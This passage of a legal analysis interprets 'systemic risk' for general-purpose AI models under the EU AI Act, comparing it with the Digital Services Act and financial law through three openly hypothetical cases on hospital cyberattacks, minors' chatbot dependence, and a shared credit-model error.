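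Guidance from 2026 doesn't appear to explain the definition either. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports on an AI Office document on how classification relates to training compute. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention only that some powerful and widely used models could pose systemic risks. In separate guidance on AI agents, the Commission takes the preliminary view that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model. This view helps identify which models have the duties, but not which of their dangers are systemic.

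### Results for the three cases

All three cases involve some of the most advanced models, and all the figures are invented. "As a guide" means asking whether the danger would fit the older law's idea of systemic risk.

| Risk | AI Act's words alone | Digital Services Act as a guide | Financial law as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attackers breach hospitals | Systemic | Systemic | Not systemic |
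| A chatbot harms minors' well-being | Not systemic | Systemic | Not systemic |
| 300 lenders share a credit error | Probably systemic | Not systemic | Systemic if lending falls sharply |

Where the answers differ, the AI Act's should prevail because the Act has its own definition of systemic risk. Whether it has one is the decisive question of the four about carrying a meaning from one law to another. The older laws can still help to measure a harm.

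### Unskilled attackers and hospitals

A model has 20,000 registered users in the EU. Without AI, unskilled attackers breach 10 EU hospitals a year. The provider estimates that they would breach 16 using weaker models that anyone can download, and 70 using the new model. Each breach costs about €8 million in cancelled treatment and repairs.

To test the capability link, the provider should compare the new model with the weaker ones, not with a world without AI. The new model accounts for 54 extra breaches a year, which cost €432 million. Breaches would more than quadruple, so the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. They would clearly endanger public health and safety. If the definition also requires a market impact, as the Code does, the cost and the disruption of hospital services are strong evidence of one.

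The provider's best objection is that the risk does not spread across the value chain. The hospitals may not use the model, so they may not be in its value chain. But the attackers are in the chain, because they use the model directly or through products that other companies have built on it. The model's ability to help attackers can therefore spread along the chain, although the harm falls on people outside it.

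The hospital risk fits the definition if the risk as a whole must be able to spread. It fits less well if the harm must spread, and the Code's wording about impact supports that reading. Yet the Code always treats large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, as a systemic risk, and their victims will often be outsiders. An interpretation that excluded such attacks would also exclude most deliberate misuse, including help with biological weapons. The hospital risk is therefore better treated as systemic.

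Reading the definition with the Digital Services Act as a guide gives the same answer. Article 34 of the Act covers public health and public security. The method in the Commission's 2023 disinformation study weighs danger and reach together, so it would account for how a few attackers can harm many patients.

The answer is different under financial law. The breaches need not disrupt any bank or financial market, so the ESRB's definition doesn't cover them. Nor does one hospital's failure cause another's. That shouldn't change the result, because the financial reading does badly on the four questions.

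The comparison with finance can still improve the provider's estimate of the risk's severity. If a breached hospital sends its patients to three others that are already full, people may die in hospitals that were not attacked. The provider should include those deaths in its estimate.

### A chatbot and the well-being of minors

A chatbot app built on an advanced model has 50 million monthly users in the EU, including 4 million minors. The provider's study finds that 6.0% of the minors develop a serious dependence on the app. When the provider runs the same app on a much smaller model, the figure is 5.8%.

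That is 240,000 children with the advanced model and 232,000 with the small one. The harm is serious, and the chatbot's reach is very large. But almost all of the harm would occur with the small model too, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and, on the AI Act's words alone, isn't systemic.

The Commission could reply that the other 8,000 children are harmed only because the model is advanced. That argument is reasonable if the study is large enough to rule out chance. But it would make the capability condition very weak for popular models, because with enough users almost any measurable difference adds up to thousands of people. The advanced model makes the harm only about 3% more likely, which is hard to call a significant increase.

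The Digital Services Act leads to the opposite answer. Article 34 covers risks to minors and mental well-being, regardless of how advanced the technology is. If the chatbot is a type of service the Act covers, its 50 million users put it above the threshold for a very large service, and the Commission could designate it as it did ChatGPT. The company would then have to assess and reduce the harm.

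Anyone arguing for the same result under the AI Act can point out that both laws protect public health and fundamental rights. This helps show that the children's dependence is the right kind of harm, but the capability condition still applies.

A company that has signed the Code can't ignore the danger, because public mental health is among the examples it must draw on. It would put the danger on its list, compare the two models and conclude that the risk isn't systemic. The Code requires it to describe this process in its report to the AI Office, so the Commission could check whether the comparison was fair. For example, a small model not tuned for conversation would be a poor baseline.

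The risk isn't systemic under financial law either, but for an unrelated reason: a child's dependence on a chatbot doesn't disrupt the financial system. If the advanced model were so persuasive that 18% of the minors became dependent, that would be 720,000 children, or 488,000 more than with the small model. The risk would then be specific to advanced capabilities and probably systemic under the AI Act, but it still wouldn't be systemic under financial law.

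### One credit model at 300 lenders

In nine member states, 300 lenders use software built on the same advanced model to approve loans to small businesses. Each lender has €200 million of these loans and €16 million of capital, which is 8% of its loans. The model predicts that 2% of the loans will default, but 5% do. The lenders recover half of what a defaulting business owes.

Each lender expected to lose 1% of its loans but loses 2.5%. The unexpected loss is €3 million per lender, or €900 million in total. If the lenders had used 300 different models with unrelated errors, some would have lent too much and others too little, and the total loss would probably have been smaller.

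Three parts of the AI Act's definition are fairly easy to apply. The model reaches the lenders, and its flaw spreads, through software that other companies built on it. The losses affect the Union market in the ordinary economic sense. None of the five protected interests closely matches a lender's losses, so the case depends on the words about market impact and reach. The Act sets no figure for a "significant" impact, but €900 million of losses in nine countries seems a reasonable candidate.

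The link to capabilities is harder to assess. Suppose the provider's previous, much weaker model made the same error. The risk could still be specific to the new model's capabilities, because all 300 lenders let the new model approve loans without a loan officer, while only 12 let the previous one do so. With the previous model, the same error would have cost €36 million.

Whether the risk is systemic depends on why the lenders removed their loan officers. If they did so because the new model can read accounts and contracts that the old one couldn't, its greater capability made the risk 25 times larger. Capability wasn't the cause if they did so because the software had become cheaper. The first explanation is more likely for a difficult task like lending, so the risk is probably systemic, but the provider would need evidence from the lenders to be sure.

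The Digital Services Act is little help here, because its list of harms doesn't include losses at lenders and no online platform is involved. It would be relevant only if the model treated some groups of borrowers unfairly, since the list covers non-discrimination and consumer protection. A provider can't use this omission to exclude the risk, because Article 3(65) of the AI Act expressly includes an impact on the market, which Article 34 of the Digital Services Act doesn't.

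Financial law is most useful in this case. The lenders have a common exposure, and a financial supervisor would ask how they will respond to the loss. Each now has €13 million of capital. If they can't raise more and want to return to a capital ratio of 8%, each can have only €162.5 million of loans, €37.5 million less than before. Across the 300 lenders, a loss of €900 million would then cut lending by €11.25 billion. Healthy businesses that never used the software would struggle to borrow.

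That would probably count as a systemic risk for the ESRB if the cut had serious consequences for the economy and the internal market. The calculation is also good evidence of a significant market impact under the AI Act. But finance can't settle the capability question, which doesn't matter to a financial supervisor.

### Common errors

People who interpret Article 3(65) with help from the older laws tend to make four mistakes. Each has a recognisable form.

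Writers who treat a shared term as a shared concept usually start with a sentence such as "systemic risk has an established meaning in EU law", then cite the ESRB Regulation or the *Amazon* judgment and never return to the wording of Article 3(65). A quick check is to replace "systemic risk" with the full definition wherever it appears. In the hospital case, the argument "these breaches threaten no system, so they are not systemic" then stops making sense, because the definition doesn't mention a system.

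Words like "cascade", "ripple" or "amplify" often turn interconnectedness into a requirement, but none of them is in the definition. A provider might write that the hospital breaches are "isolated incidents" because each hospital has its own network. That would be relevant to how far the damage spreads after a breach, but not to how many attackers the model could help.

An imported user threshold is the easiest mistake to spot because it comes with a number, such as 45 million users, 10,000 business users or 10% of the population. Applying a threshold could wrongly exclude the grave risk from the hospital model because it has only 20,000 users. It could also wrongly include the chatbot's risk because the chatbot has 50 million users, even though small models pose the same risk. The Code treats the number of users, including people who use products built on the model, as a possible source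 of risk, but sets no minimum. Anyone who cites the number of users should also estimate how many people the harm could reach.

The last mistake is to let a borrowed list of harms override the capability link. People make it when they conclude from "Article 34 protects minors" that "the provider must treat this as a systemic risk" without comparing the model with a weaker one. The mistake is tempting because the harm is often real and serious. The chatbot case shows why the comparison matters, since the advanced model would harm 240,000 children and a small model would harm 232,000. Harm on that scale is a reason to regulate the app, but not to call the danger specific to advanced models.
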